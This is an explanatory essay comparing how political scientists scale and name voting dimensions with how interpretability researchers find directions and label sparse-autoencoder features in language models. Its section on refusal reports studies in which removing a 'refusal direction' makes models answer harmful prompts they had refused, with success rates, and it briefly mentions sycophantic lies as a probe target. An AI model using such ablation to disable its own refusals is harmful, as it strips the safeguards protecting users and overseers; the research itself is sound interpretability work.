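In the table of five fictitious legislators, the minorities number 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 8. The best single line gets one entry wrong, so its APRE is 7/8, or 0.875. With two dimensions, we can place the legislators in a circle in the order Cole, Adams, Baker, Diaz, Evans, and a straight line can then separate the yeas from the nays on each of the five votes. This raises APRE by 0.125, to 1. All of that gain comes from Vote 5, and we can't tell from the table whether that vote raised a second issue or a legislator just voted unusually.

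The same problem arises on a larger scale in real chambers. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) point out in *Polarization and Ideology* that adding dimensions can always account for more votes, and that 100 dimensions are enough to reproduce every vote of 101 members. Researchers therefore have to decide which unexplained votes to treat as random. The theory behind the voting models assumes some number of dimensions but doesn't specify it, and W-NOMINATE has no formal test for it. Other methods allow criteria such as AIC and BIC, which penalise each extra parameter, but researchers still have to choose the size of the penalty.

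Experts have therefore found different numbers of dimensions in the same Congress. Poole and Rosenthal settled on about one and a half, while Heckman and Snyder, using factor analysis, found at least five. In *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011) offer a way to combine the two results. They group legislators with similar voting records, subtract the group averages, and then look for new groups in what remains. For the 108th Senate (2003 and 2004), the first pass gave essentially a single party dimension, and the second gave a different grouping based on issues.

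A small gain in overall fit can also hide a large gain for a few people. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012) reports that one dimension fits 98 per cent of the votes in the 2009–10 House, but only 80.0 per cent of those cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed foreign military involvement. The model's errors on Paul's votes follow a pattern, but they barely affect the overall figure because he is one of more than 400 members.

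### Legislatures with a known number of dimensions

To find out how party divisions affect this judgment, Aldrich and colleagues simulated 3,600 legislatures in which they knew the true number of dimensions. Each had 101 members and 525 votes, the average number for a Senate between 1945 and 2010. Members' preferences varied independently on one to twenty dimensions. The researchers divided the members into two parties and moved the party means apart on one to four of those dimensions, by up to seven times the standard deviation within a party. They drew proposals and status quos at random, and members tended to vote for whichever was nearer to their own preferences. The simulation had no leaders who put pressure on members or kept bills off the floor.

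With no gap between the parties, W-NOMINATE's first dimension fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only when the true number of dimensions was three or fewer. With a gap of three standard deviations, the fit was typically in the real Senate's range whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen, and adding dimensions to the model improved it little. As the gap grew further, the results looked increasingly one-dimensional, except in some runs where the parties differed on only one dimension. A gap of three or four standard deviations resembles that in the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War.

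Two opposed parties can make voting look one-dimensional even when members differ on several dimensions. Suppose two equal parties have means D apart on each of k dimensions, and members vary around their party's mean independently on each dimension, with a standard deviation of 1. Across the whole chamber, the variance along the line joining the two means is 1 + kD²/4, while the variance in every perpendicular direction is 1. With k = 4 and D = 4, the ratio is 17 to 1. A model fitted to predict as many votes as possible will use its first dimension for the line between the parties, and disagreements within each party will look like noise.

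Aldrich and colleagues propose scaling each party separately, which removes the gap. In the simulations, the fit within parties barely changed as the parties moved apart. It indicated roughly the right number of dimensions, though one too few in one of the settings they show.

They then applied both methods to the US Senate from 1945 to 2010. When they scaled all senators together, the first dimension explained more and more of the votes over time, until a second added almost nothing. When they scaled Democrats and Republicans separately, this trend disappeared, and the number of dimensions may even have risen slightly in recent years. Together, these results resemble the simulations with five dimensions and a growing party gap more than those with one dimension.

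This is a comparison by eye, and it assumes votes that divide a party reach the floor at random. The record within a party could mislead if leaders block many of those votes, or if everything apart from party is noise, because noise takes many dimensions to fit. Aldrich and colleagues think the noise explanation is unlikely, since members hold fairly consistent positions over the years, even relative to their own party. I don't take the study as proof that the Senate has five dimensions, but it means that a good one-dimensional fit is weak evidence against five.

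Civil rights and abortion both moved onto the first dimension after the parties took opposite sides on them. The label "liberal–conservative" therefore covers a set of issues that changes over time, whether the dimension measures ideology or party loyalty.

### Contrast sets are two groups by construction

Mean differences and probes both start from two opposed groups of texts. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a single direction, however many properties distinguish the groups. An ordinary linear probe for two classes also returns a single direction. In voting studies, a single dimension is at least an empirical result, because more dimensions could have been needed to fit the votes.

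In an example invented for this reference, a researcher collects a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The sets' means differ by one standard deviation on each of four attributes: how dangerous the subject is, how blunt the wording is, how short the request is, and how often it mentions other people. Within each set, the attributes are independent and normally distributed. Each attribute has its own coordinate in the hidden state. The researcher computes the difference between the two sets' mean hidden states and labels it "danger".

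The mean difference weights all four attributes equally, so a request's score is their sum. The sets' mean scores differ by 4 and the standard deviation within each set is √4 = 2, so the sets are two standard deviations apart. The AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups, is the chance that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. For two normal groups d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is about 0.92 for the sum and 0.76 for danger alone, so mixing in the other three attributes makes the "danger" direction look much better.

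Within the harmful set, however, the score correlates only 0.5 with danger, and just as strongly with bluntness, shortness and mentions of other people. Given two harmful requests, it ranks the more dangerous one higher only two times in three. Larger gaps between the sets make the problem harder to see:

| Gap on each attribute | AUROC, danger alone | AUROC, pooled score | Variance on first principal component | Correlation with danger within a set |
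|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 62.5% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 85% | 0.5 |

By the last row, the classifier is nearly perfect and almost any researcher would conclude that there is one strong dimension, even though the four attributes are still unrelated within each set.

Fitting a probe can change the direction a great deal, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of a model's refusals and wrong answers, the mean difference had 96 per cent of its length in the plane of the top two principal components, against 47 per cent for the probe. A probe still uses any attribute that helps to separate the two sets, so in the example above it would find the same direction as the mean difference.

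Varying the comparison helps more. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) recommends contrasting a target with several baselines and averaging the differences, so that incidental properties cancel. To isolate edibility in "hot dog", it compares the phrase with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog", so that anger, size and being a pet average out. But all three baselines are animals and a hot dog is not, so the average could just as well be a direction for "not an animal". More baselines help only if they differ from one another in the property that might be confused with the one being isolated.

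Another option is to look at the differences one pair at a time instead of averaging them straight away. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) takes pairs of minimally different statements with opposite truth values and finds the dominant direction among the differences in their hidden states. We can then measure how much of the difference lies along that direction.

### Is refusal one direction?

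The best-known claim of this kind is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In each of 13 chat models, the paper found a direction whose removal stopped refusals of harmful requests and whose addition caused refusals of harmless ones. The harmful and harmless requests came from different source datasets, so the two groups may differ in many ways besides harmfulness. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later used optimisation to find several independent refusal directions, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal.

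Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, did something close to scaling each party separately. They computed a mean-difference direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, from refusing to help with crimes to refusing to answer questions that are too vague. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

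Two refusal directions can have a cosine of about 0.5 even if their categories share little, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two refusal categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, because the three sets have nothing special in common. The averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the harmless average are 60 degrees apart, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

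Removing the directions is more informative. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single category made the model answer at most 14.1 per cent of the harmful prompts it had refused. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories made it answer 81.1 per cent. The gap was much smaller in Qwen-7B, where the figures were 73.5 per cent for the best single category and 87.1 per cent for the mixture. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, which the mixture captures better than any single category does, and that each kind also has components of its own.

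When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead, all eleven had similar effects. At the strength they report for Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts and 93 per cent of harmless ones. They describe this as a single control knob. But they scored each response only as a refusal or an answer, and a measure with two values can't reveal more than one dimension. The refusals did differ in wording. Some directions produced reminders that the model is not human, and others produced moral judgments or short expressions of confusion.

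*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also provides evidence for the simpler account. It searched three models for several directions that separate harmful from harmless requests. The separation dropped steeply after the first direction, and the study calls refusal across languages effectively one-dimensional. This doesn't contradict Joad and colleagues, because they varied the reason for refusing, while *Minionese* varied the language and kept the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

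### Is truth one direction?

With truth, researchers noticed the problem because a probe failed. Probes trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" often went wrong on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

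h = m + τg + τpq,

where m is an average, g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. Among affirmative statements, true and false differ along g + q. Among negated ones, they differ along g − q. If we apply the first direction to negated statements, the gap between true and false is proportional to

(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

When g is longer than q, the probe still works. When they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and when q is longer, its answers are reversed. A training set with only affirmative statements can't separate g from q, but adding negated statements makes this possible. Similarly, votes cast on strict party lines can't separate the issues that divide the parties.

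The two-direction classifier detected lies in realistic scenarios with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. But in an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, the team said they could not rule out that g is itself a combination of other features, because nobody can test every possible change in the texts.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, q explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and g about 10 per cent. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, q and g each explained about 33 per cent, and in the middle layers g explained more than q. Poulis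 and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a general fact about truth.

Even in later layers, g does not cover everything that people call true. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was available, but along a different direction. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The five-city statements were also longer, which may account for some of the drop.

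Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and fiction, worked well on the other four. They scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general one.

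They are right about failed transfer, but the joint probe is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems. If every kind of truth had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the sum of those directions would still separate true from false in every dataset, though less sharply. Successful transfer is better evidence. If a probe trained only on definitions also works on fiction, it must be detecting something that the two datasets share. That could be truth or a by-product of the way another language model wrote the false statements.

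"True" and "false" may not be opposite ends of one line. Across 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the direction for "is true" was not the reverse of the direction for "is false". We should expect some of this from any probe with more than two classes. If three groups are equally far apart, the directions from their centre to any two of them have a cosine of −0.5, while exactly opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

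### When a few tokens supply the dimension

The two groups can also be groups of tokens. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a small number of tokens, often including the first token of the text. These massive activations are largely unrelated to the text's subject. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models and found that a single principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduced the component's share from 97 to 3 per cent.

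This makes explained variance a poor measure of how well an SAE works, in much the same way that polarisation makes APRE a poor guide to dimensions. If the dominant component has a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained.

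The same component also distorts the ranking of features. Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The TopK objective causes this because it limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate. Many different sets of features can add up to the dominant component while their other parts cancel, and each training run produces a different set. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation, which is why that feature seems so important.

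Delisle and Tan remove the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards, which resembles scaling each party separately. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Two Gemma models, in which the component was weakest, had not shown the problem. Across all features, the share that reappeared was still only 44–68 per cent, so most of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found remains. But researchers often choose features to study and label from the top of an importance ranking. Without this correction, most of the features they labelled in the worst-affected models would be arbitrary pieces of one component.

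## Who named the dimension, and on what evidence?

After an analyst decides how many axes to fit and how to rotate them, someone still has to name them. The political scientist Adam Bonica points out that "ideology" is researchers' interpretation of the scores, not an objective built into the model.

### How the voting dimensions got their names

Poole and Rosenthal (1983) were already writing about senators' liberal-conservative positions in *The Polarization of American Politics*, two years before they published NOMINATE. To decide what an axis represented, they looked at which legislators sat at its ends and which votes divided the chamber along it.

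McCarty and colleagues' map of the Senate of 1967 and 1968 places northern Democrats on the left of the first axis and southern Democrats and most Republicans on the right. Readers who know the senators will recognise liberals on one side and conservatives on the other. The second axis runs from the southern Democrats at the top, through the northern Democrats, to the Republicans near the bottom. That order fits the Democrats' split over civil rights but makes little sense as a scale of economic opinion.

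The dividing lines are a second clue. If a vote's line is vertical on the map, only the first coordinate matters for that vote, and if it is horizontal, only the second does. Almost all southern Democrats in the House voted against the Open Housing Act of 1968, as did a large bloc of Republicans from the Midwest and West. McCarty and colleagues use this vote, which split both parties, to show why modeling the 1960s takes two dimensions.

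Analysts also used a numerical rule to name the second dimension, which *Ideal Points and American Political Development* (Bateman and Lapinski 2016) describes. For each vote, they compared the proportional reduction in error with one dimension and with two, and noted the vote's subject if the second dimension raised the figure by at least 0.2. If 40 members are in the minority on a vote, and one dimension makes 30 errors while two make 20, the figure rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the subject counts. Analysts then named the dimension after the subjects that came up most often in the periods when it helped most.

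That name kept changing. From 1865 to 1896 it was silver and the currency. From the turn of the century to the 1940s there was no consistent pattern, and after the Second World War it was civil rights. McCarty and colleagues describe the later content as a "grab-bag" of social issues such as abortion, gay rights and gun control. The "civil rights" label has a narrower basis than its familiarity suggests. According to Bateman and Lapinski, the subject met the threshold in most Senates from 1949 on, but in only one House, that of 1965 and 1966. In their view, Poole and Rosenthal offered so many labels because they recognized that the content was unstable. Schickler and Caughey, in *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology*, likewise warn that a dimension's ideological meaning can change over time.

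The rule can't be used to name the first dimension, because it selects votes which that dimension explains badly. The votes that the first dimension explains well cover almost everything Congress deals with. McCarty and colleagues think these votes all concern the role of government in the economy, but that is their own interpretation.

### Why the ends of a scale fit many names

Philip Wallach and James Wallner, two critics of the ideological reading, discuss four senators in LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process*. Bernie Sanders and Cory Booker score about −0.5, and Ben Sasse and Mike Lee score above 0.8. The labels "liberal" and "conservative" fit the two pairs, but so do "toes the Democratic line" and "toes the Republican line". Wallach and Wallner say that nothing in the algorithm favours one set of labels over the other.

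Studying legislators with extreme scores more closely won't settle whether the dimension should be named for conservatism or for attachment to the Republican Party. Suppose that each property has a correlation of 0.8 with the score, that all three follow normal distributions, and that the two properties are unrelated among legislators with the same score. A legislator two standard deviations above the average score then has a 0.996 probability of being above average in conservatism, and the same probability of being above average in attachment to the party. The chance of being above average on only one is less than 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 2 for a legislator with an average score. The legislators who provide evidence for one name over the other are therefore mostly in the middle, where analysts seldom look when naming a dimension.

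### The case against "ideology"

Evidence also supports the partisan reading. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee separated the Senate's disputes over ideological questions from the many with no evident ideological content, and found that the parties fight over both. Lee traces much of this fighting to competition for power. Senators can help or hurt a president by how they handle the president's agenda, so an issue can divide the parties just because the president has taken it up. The parties also fight over good-government measures and vote in blocs on procedure. Roll Call's *Ideology Isn’t Source of All Partisanship* (2013) quotes Lee's remark that the public sees such conflict as "bickering", while political scientists have tended to take it as a sign of principle.

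Votes of this kind load on the first dimension, meaning that a member's position on it predicts them well. The table of five fictitious legislators shows why. On Vote 2, Adams and Baker vote yea and the other three vote nay. If Adams and Baker are the opposition party, the vote could be about cutting welfare or investigating the president's travel expenses, and the entries, ordering and fit would be the same. A probability model also places the two sides far apart when they split cleanly. If leaders schedule more votes on the president's expenses, the parties can therefore look more polarised even if no member has changed their mind about policy.

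Bateman and Lapinski note that in parliaments, the opposition often votes as a bloc against the government's proposals, even when they would move policy in the direction it wants. The same scaling methods then produce a dimension that separates government from opposition, which few people would call ideology.

The scores also leave out issues that never reach a floor vote. Booker and Mike Lee are near opposite ends of the scale, yet they worked together on bills about criminal sentencing, medical marijuana and farm programmes, none of which got a vote. In the LegBranch essay, Wallach and Wallner blame party leaders, who block votes on issues that would split their own party. They cite a study by Dougherty, Lynch and Madonna of House votes from 1875 to 1997, which found evidence that restrictive rules reduce the number of dimensions in the voting record.

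This is a good reason not to treat the gap between the parties as a measure of everything they disagree about. It is a weaker reason to reject the names given to the ends of the dimension, since a liberal and a conservative can both want shorter prison sentences. A few chosen bills also can't show how common such agreement is.

### McCarty's defence

McCarty (2016), a co-author of Poole and Rosenthal, grants in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE* that many of the criticisms are valid but argues that critics overstate their practical importance. McCarty also argues that the alternatives are either impractical for most historical work or don't solve the underlying problems.

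Part of the defence is to make a more modest claim about what the scores measure. McCarty calls it "ideo-lite", as opposed to the "theory-seminar" ideologies of intellectuals. The idea draws on the public opinion scholar Philip Converse, who defined a belief system by how far its parts constrain one another. Constraint exists if, for example, a member's vote on the minimum wage lets you guess their vote on taxes. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* treats the term "ideo-lite" as a concession that the scores capture something only a bit like ideology.

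Under the modest definition, "ideology" means only that positions on different issues predict one another, so any dimension that fits many votes counts as ideology and the label is hard to refute. Even a dimension that separated two teams who always voted against each other out of pure rivalry would qualify. Bateman and Lapinski object that Poole and Rosenthal turned a way of measuring ideology into its definition, whereas Converse judged whether people were liberal by the substance of their opinions.

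McCarty also has evidence that doesn't depend on the definition. On a set of measures that a Republican administration proposed, the scores explain significant differences among Republicans that party membership can't. A graded measure of party loyalty could also vary within the party, but it would predict different votes. Loyal Republicans should support their own administration's bills, while conservative ones should resist bills that enlarge the role of government. In September 2008, about two thirds of House Republicans voted against the first version of the bank rescue that President George W. Bush's administration had asked for, although their leaders supported it. On that vote, at least, the conservative position differed from the leadership's.

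Older findings also count against the simplest partisan reading. Poole and Rosenthal found considerable variation within each party in the Senate from 1959 to 1980, but senators from the same state and party tended to be very similar, so the differences within parties are not just noise. Party leaders also don't sit at the extremes, as they should if the scores measured obedience to them. In the Congress of 2015 and 2016, Mitch McConnell scored 0.404 and Paul Ryan 0.555, and many Republicans were to their right.

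Wallach and Wallner accept the point about leaders but propose a different rival label. In their view, members at the extremes often vote as their party's most committed activists demand. This explanation is much harder to rule out because it is compatible with the differences among Republicans. It even predicts that two senators from the same state and party will be similar, because they answer to the same activists. McCarty's evidence is enough to reject "party membership" as a label for the first dimension, but "conservatism" and "answering to conservative activists" both remain possible.

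McCarty also shows how analysts can sometimes do without a name for the axis, by projecting each legislator onto the line that a particular vote turns on. Let d₁ and d₂ be the directed distances between the vote's two outcomes on the two axes, and let w be the weight on the second axis. A legislator at (x₁, x₂) then has the projected position

(d₁x₁ + w·d₂x₂) / √(d₁² + w²d₂²).

With d₁ = 0.3, d₂ = 0.8 and w = 0.5, a legislator at (0.2, 0.8) has a projected position of 0.76, and one at (0.8, −0.2) has 0.32. The second legislator is further right on the first axis, but the first has the higher projected position on this bill. This projected position can be labeled "position on the open-housing bill", which is a much smaller claim than "ideology". As McCarty notes, it still depends on all the other votes, because they determine where each legislator is on the map.

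### How a language model names a feature

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers have therefore automated much the same procedure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow these steps for each feature:

1. Collect up to 15 of the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Give them to a language model and ask for a short description, such as "math expressions".
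3. Build a test set of 50 texts that activate the feature, at varying strengths, and 50 random texts that don't.
4. Give the description and the test texts to a separate copy of the model, and ask which texts activate the feature.
5. Report the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

Naming the first voting dimension involved nothing like the last three steps. Those steps improve on only choosing a word because they turn the description into a prediction that can fail.

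Researchers call this kind of test "detection". In a variant called fuzzing, the scoring model receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In a test called simulation, it predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

### What a good score leaves open

Suppose a feature activates only on French recipes, and the model describes it as "text about food". All 50 activating texts are about food, so the scoring model gets them right. If 4 per cent of ordinary texts are about food, the scoring model will wrongly predict that two of the 50 random texts activate the feature, and the description will score 0.98.

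Replacing 25 of the random texts with near misses, such as Italian recipes, lowers the score to 0.74, because the description wrongly covers all 25 plus one of the remaining random texts. The description does even worse in ordinary use. If the feature activates on one text in 10,000 and one text in 25 is about food, only one food text in 400 activates the feature, so anyone who relied on the feature to find texts about food would miss nearly all of them.

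Random texts contain few near misses, so they do little to penalise a description that is too broad. The test is better at catching descriptions that are too narrow, but only if it includes weak activations. Korznikov and colleagues include them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses only the strongest activations for detection, so its test can't show whether a feature responds to something else at lower strengths.

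A description of what activates a feature also does not establish what the feature does to the model's output. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat descriptions of activation and descriptions of effect as different kinds, each with its own predictions. They also recommend checking for "descriptive collision", which occurs when a description also fits unrelated features. "Text about food" might fit a feature for restaurant hygiene rules as well as one for French recipes.

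### How much the pipeline decides

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the feature or on choices the researcher makes. For SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, they varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. On Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent. The type of SAE had its largest share, 11 per cent, in detection scores on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50 per cent.

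To see whether individual features kept their scores, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is close to 1 if each feature keeps its own score when conditions change, and close to 0 if the differences between features are mostly noise. With new draws, detection had an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and simulation had an ICC slightly below zero on both. Rewording the description mattered much less, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93 for these two tests. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A low ICC can also mean that the features are all about equally good, but then there is little point in ranking them.

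A second audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Across five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds, the automated labelling score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. This stability is compatible with the first audit's results because Chanin's figure is an average over many features, so errors in their individual scores largely cancel. Van der Ben and colleagues also found fairly steady averages on Pythia, where mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. The average may be good enough to describe a whole SAE, but trusting the label on one feature requires that feature's own score, which is unstable.

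Even steady averages may not show which SAE is better. Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three seeds each and found that only seven of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish the four. The labelling score was not one of the seven, four of which measure reconstruction. Two other metrics, which measure how deleting features affects probes, got worse at some settings as training went on, and Chanin advises against using them at all.

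Chanin also checked several metrics against synthetic activations with known features, but automated labelling cannot be checked this way because synthetic features have no meaning to put into words. The low noise is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. Chanin points out that a metric can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing.

### Scores for random features

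A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what an SAE would score if it had learned little or nothing. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for automated labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 for predicting a concept from features and 0.73 for editing one fact without disturbing others, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both.

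The labelling result is less damaging than it looks. The baseline that came closest kept each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point but let the encoder learn freely. The descriptions and their scores depend only on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, so a learned encoder could produce good labels by itself. The decoder was not very random either, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

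Fixing the encoder at random values is the fairer test for labels. In that baseline, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7, so learning does matter. But that is still a lot of features with a decent score, given that random values determine when they activate. Some of the descriptions from the partly random SAEs sound like discoveries, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

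In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead, replacing the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled the features automatically. In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores dropped to about chance.

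The labels on features in the random models may well be correct. A random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so a feature can respond to that word and a label can name it. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The labelling score doesn't reflect this difference, because an accurate label scores well however trivial the feature is.

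Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable for individual features even when only the wording changed. This matters less here because Heap and colleagues compared whole SAEs, using 100 features from each.

### Stating the prediction first

A name chosen by looking at the extremes of a dimension is a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by writing down what it and a rival name each predict before they look at new cases. For the first voting dimension, an analyst could pick spending bills from Republican presidents and state which Republicans should vote no if the scores measure conservatism, and which should vote no if they measure loyalty. The analyst would also have to leave those votes out when estimating the scores, because otherwise the scores would be partly based on the votes used to test them.

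The same approach works for SAE features, and researchers can write the test cases themselves. The label about future events and deadlines has rivals such as "any date or time" and "obligations". "The war ended on 8 May 1945" contains a date but no future event, "You must wear a helmet" is an obligation without a deadline, and "She will marry him" is about the future but has no date. If the original label is right, "The report is due on Friday" should activate the feature strongly, and the other three sentences should not. Unlike most random texts, such sentences can distinguish the three labels.

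The researcher should also fix the threshold for "activates" in advance and run the automated test on several random draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores as unreliable if the ICC is below 0.5, and distrusting a list of top features if its overlap with the list from another draw is less than twice what chance would produce. Running the same test on an SAE with a random encoder, or on a randomised model, shows how much of the score arises without learning. If the label fails, the researcher can revise it to fit the counterexamples, but must test the new label on new texts, having used the old ones to choose it.

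## Does the score agree with other measures of the same thing?

Testing a label on new votes or new texts still relies on one scoring method. A test of convergent validity compares those scores with scores from a second method. If the two methods measure the same construct but go wrong for different reasons, they should rank the same cases in a similar order.

Reliability, a method's agreement with itself, is a weaker property, and an error that recurs in every run can raise it, as Chanin's warning about steady metrics implies. For example, a score might be the sum of three independent parts: the construct, with a variance of 1; a quirk of the method that recurs in every run, also with a variance of 1; and random noise, with a variance of 0.5. Two runs of the method share the construct and the quirk, so they correlate at 2/2.5, or 0.8. A second method with the same amount of noise and an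 unrelated quirk of the same size shares only the construct with the first, so the two methods correlate at 1/2.5, or 0.4.

### Six scores for the same candidates

People who lose elections to Congress never vote there, so political scientists have looked for other ways to place them on a liberal–conservative scale. Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw (2017) compared six of the resulting scores, whose creators had all described them as measures of ideology.

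| Source of the score | What the method assumes | What else could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy questionnaires | Candidates answer according to their positions | Candidates may misstate their positions during a campaign |
| Votes in a state legislature | Members vote for the nearer option | Party leaders' control of the agenda varies between states |
| Expert ratings | The experts' errors cancel out | Establishment support can make a candidate look moderate |
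| Survey respondents' ratings | Errors cancel out after a correction for how each person uses the scale | A bombastic style can make a candidate look extreme |
| Twitter followers | People follow candidates close to their own views | Outspoken candidates may attract extreme followers |
| Campaign donors | People give to candidates close to their own views | Geography matters, and some donors target close races |

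Bonica's campaign-finance scores, or CF-scores, use records of how much each donor gave to each candidate. The method places two candidates near each other when they draw on similar donors. It doesn't need voting records, so it covers challengers as well as members of Congress.

All six scores separate the parties well, typically placing more than 95 per cent of candidates in the correct party. They agree much less within each party, where the average correlation between two scores was 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans. Squaring these correlations shows that one score explains about 32 per cent of the variance in another among Democrats and 18 per cent among Republicans.

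A strong correlation across all candidates is compatible with almost any degree of agreement within the parties. Take two equal parties whose means are D apart on both scores, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each party. If the scores correlate at r within each party, the correlation across all candidates is

(r + D²/4) / (1 + D²/4).

With D = 4, each score puts about 98 per cent of candidates on the correct side. The overall correlation is 0.88 if r is 0.42, and still 0.80 if r is zero. Two scores that agree only on party can therefore correlate strongly and seem to validate each other.

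The disagreements can be large for individual politicians. Dave Reichert, a Republican congressman, ranked among the most liberal members of his party in 2010 based on his votes, but in its conservative wing based on his donors. Henry Waxman ranked among the most liberal Democrats based on his votes, but in several Congresses he ranked in the more conservative half of the party based on his donors.

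Tausanovitch and Warshaw offer two explanations: the scores may not share a common dimension of ideology, or they may share one and measure it with a lot of error. Reliability helps to choose between them. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the quantities being measured is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Two scores that each have a reliability of 0.42 among Republicans could correlate at 0.42 while measuring exactly the same thing. If each had a reliability of 0.9, the underlying correlation would be only about 0.47, and measurement error would explain little of the disagreement.

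Random noise also can't easily explain why the scores differ on polarisation, since it could blur a trend but shouldn't move it from one party to the other. Between 1980 and 2012, DW-NOMINATE shows the parties moving steadily apart, with nearly all of the movement among Republicans. Donor scores show the parties moving apart only from the mid-1990s, with most of the movement among Democrats.

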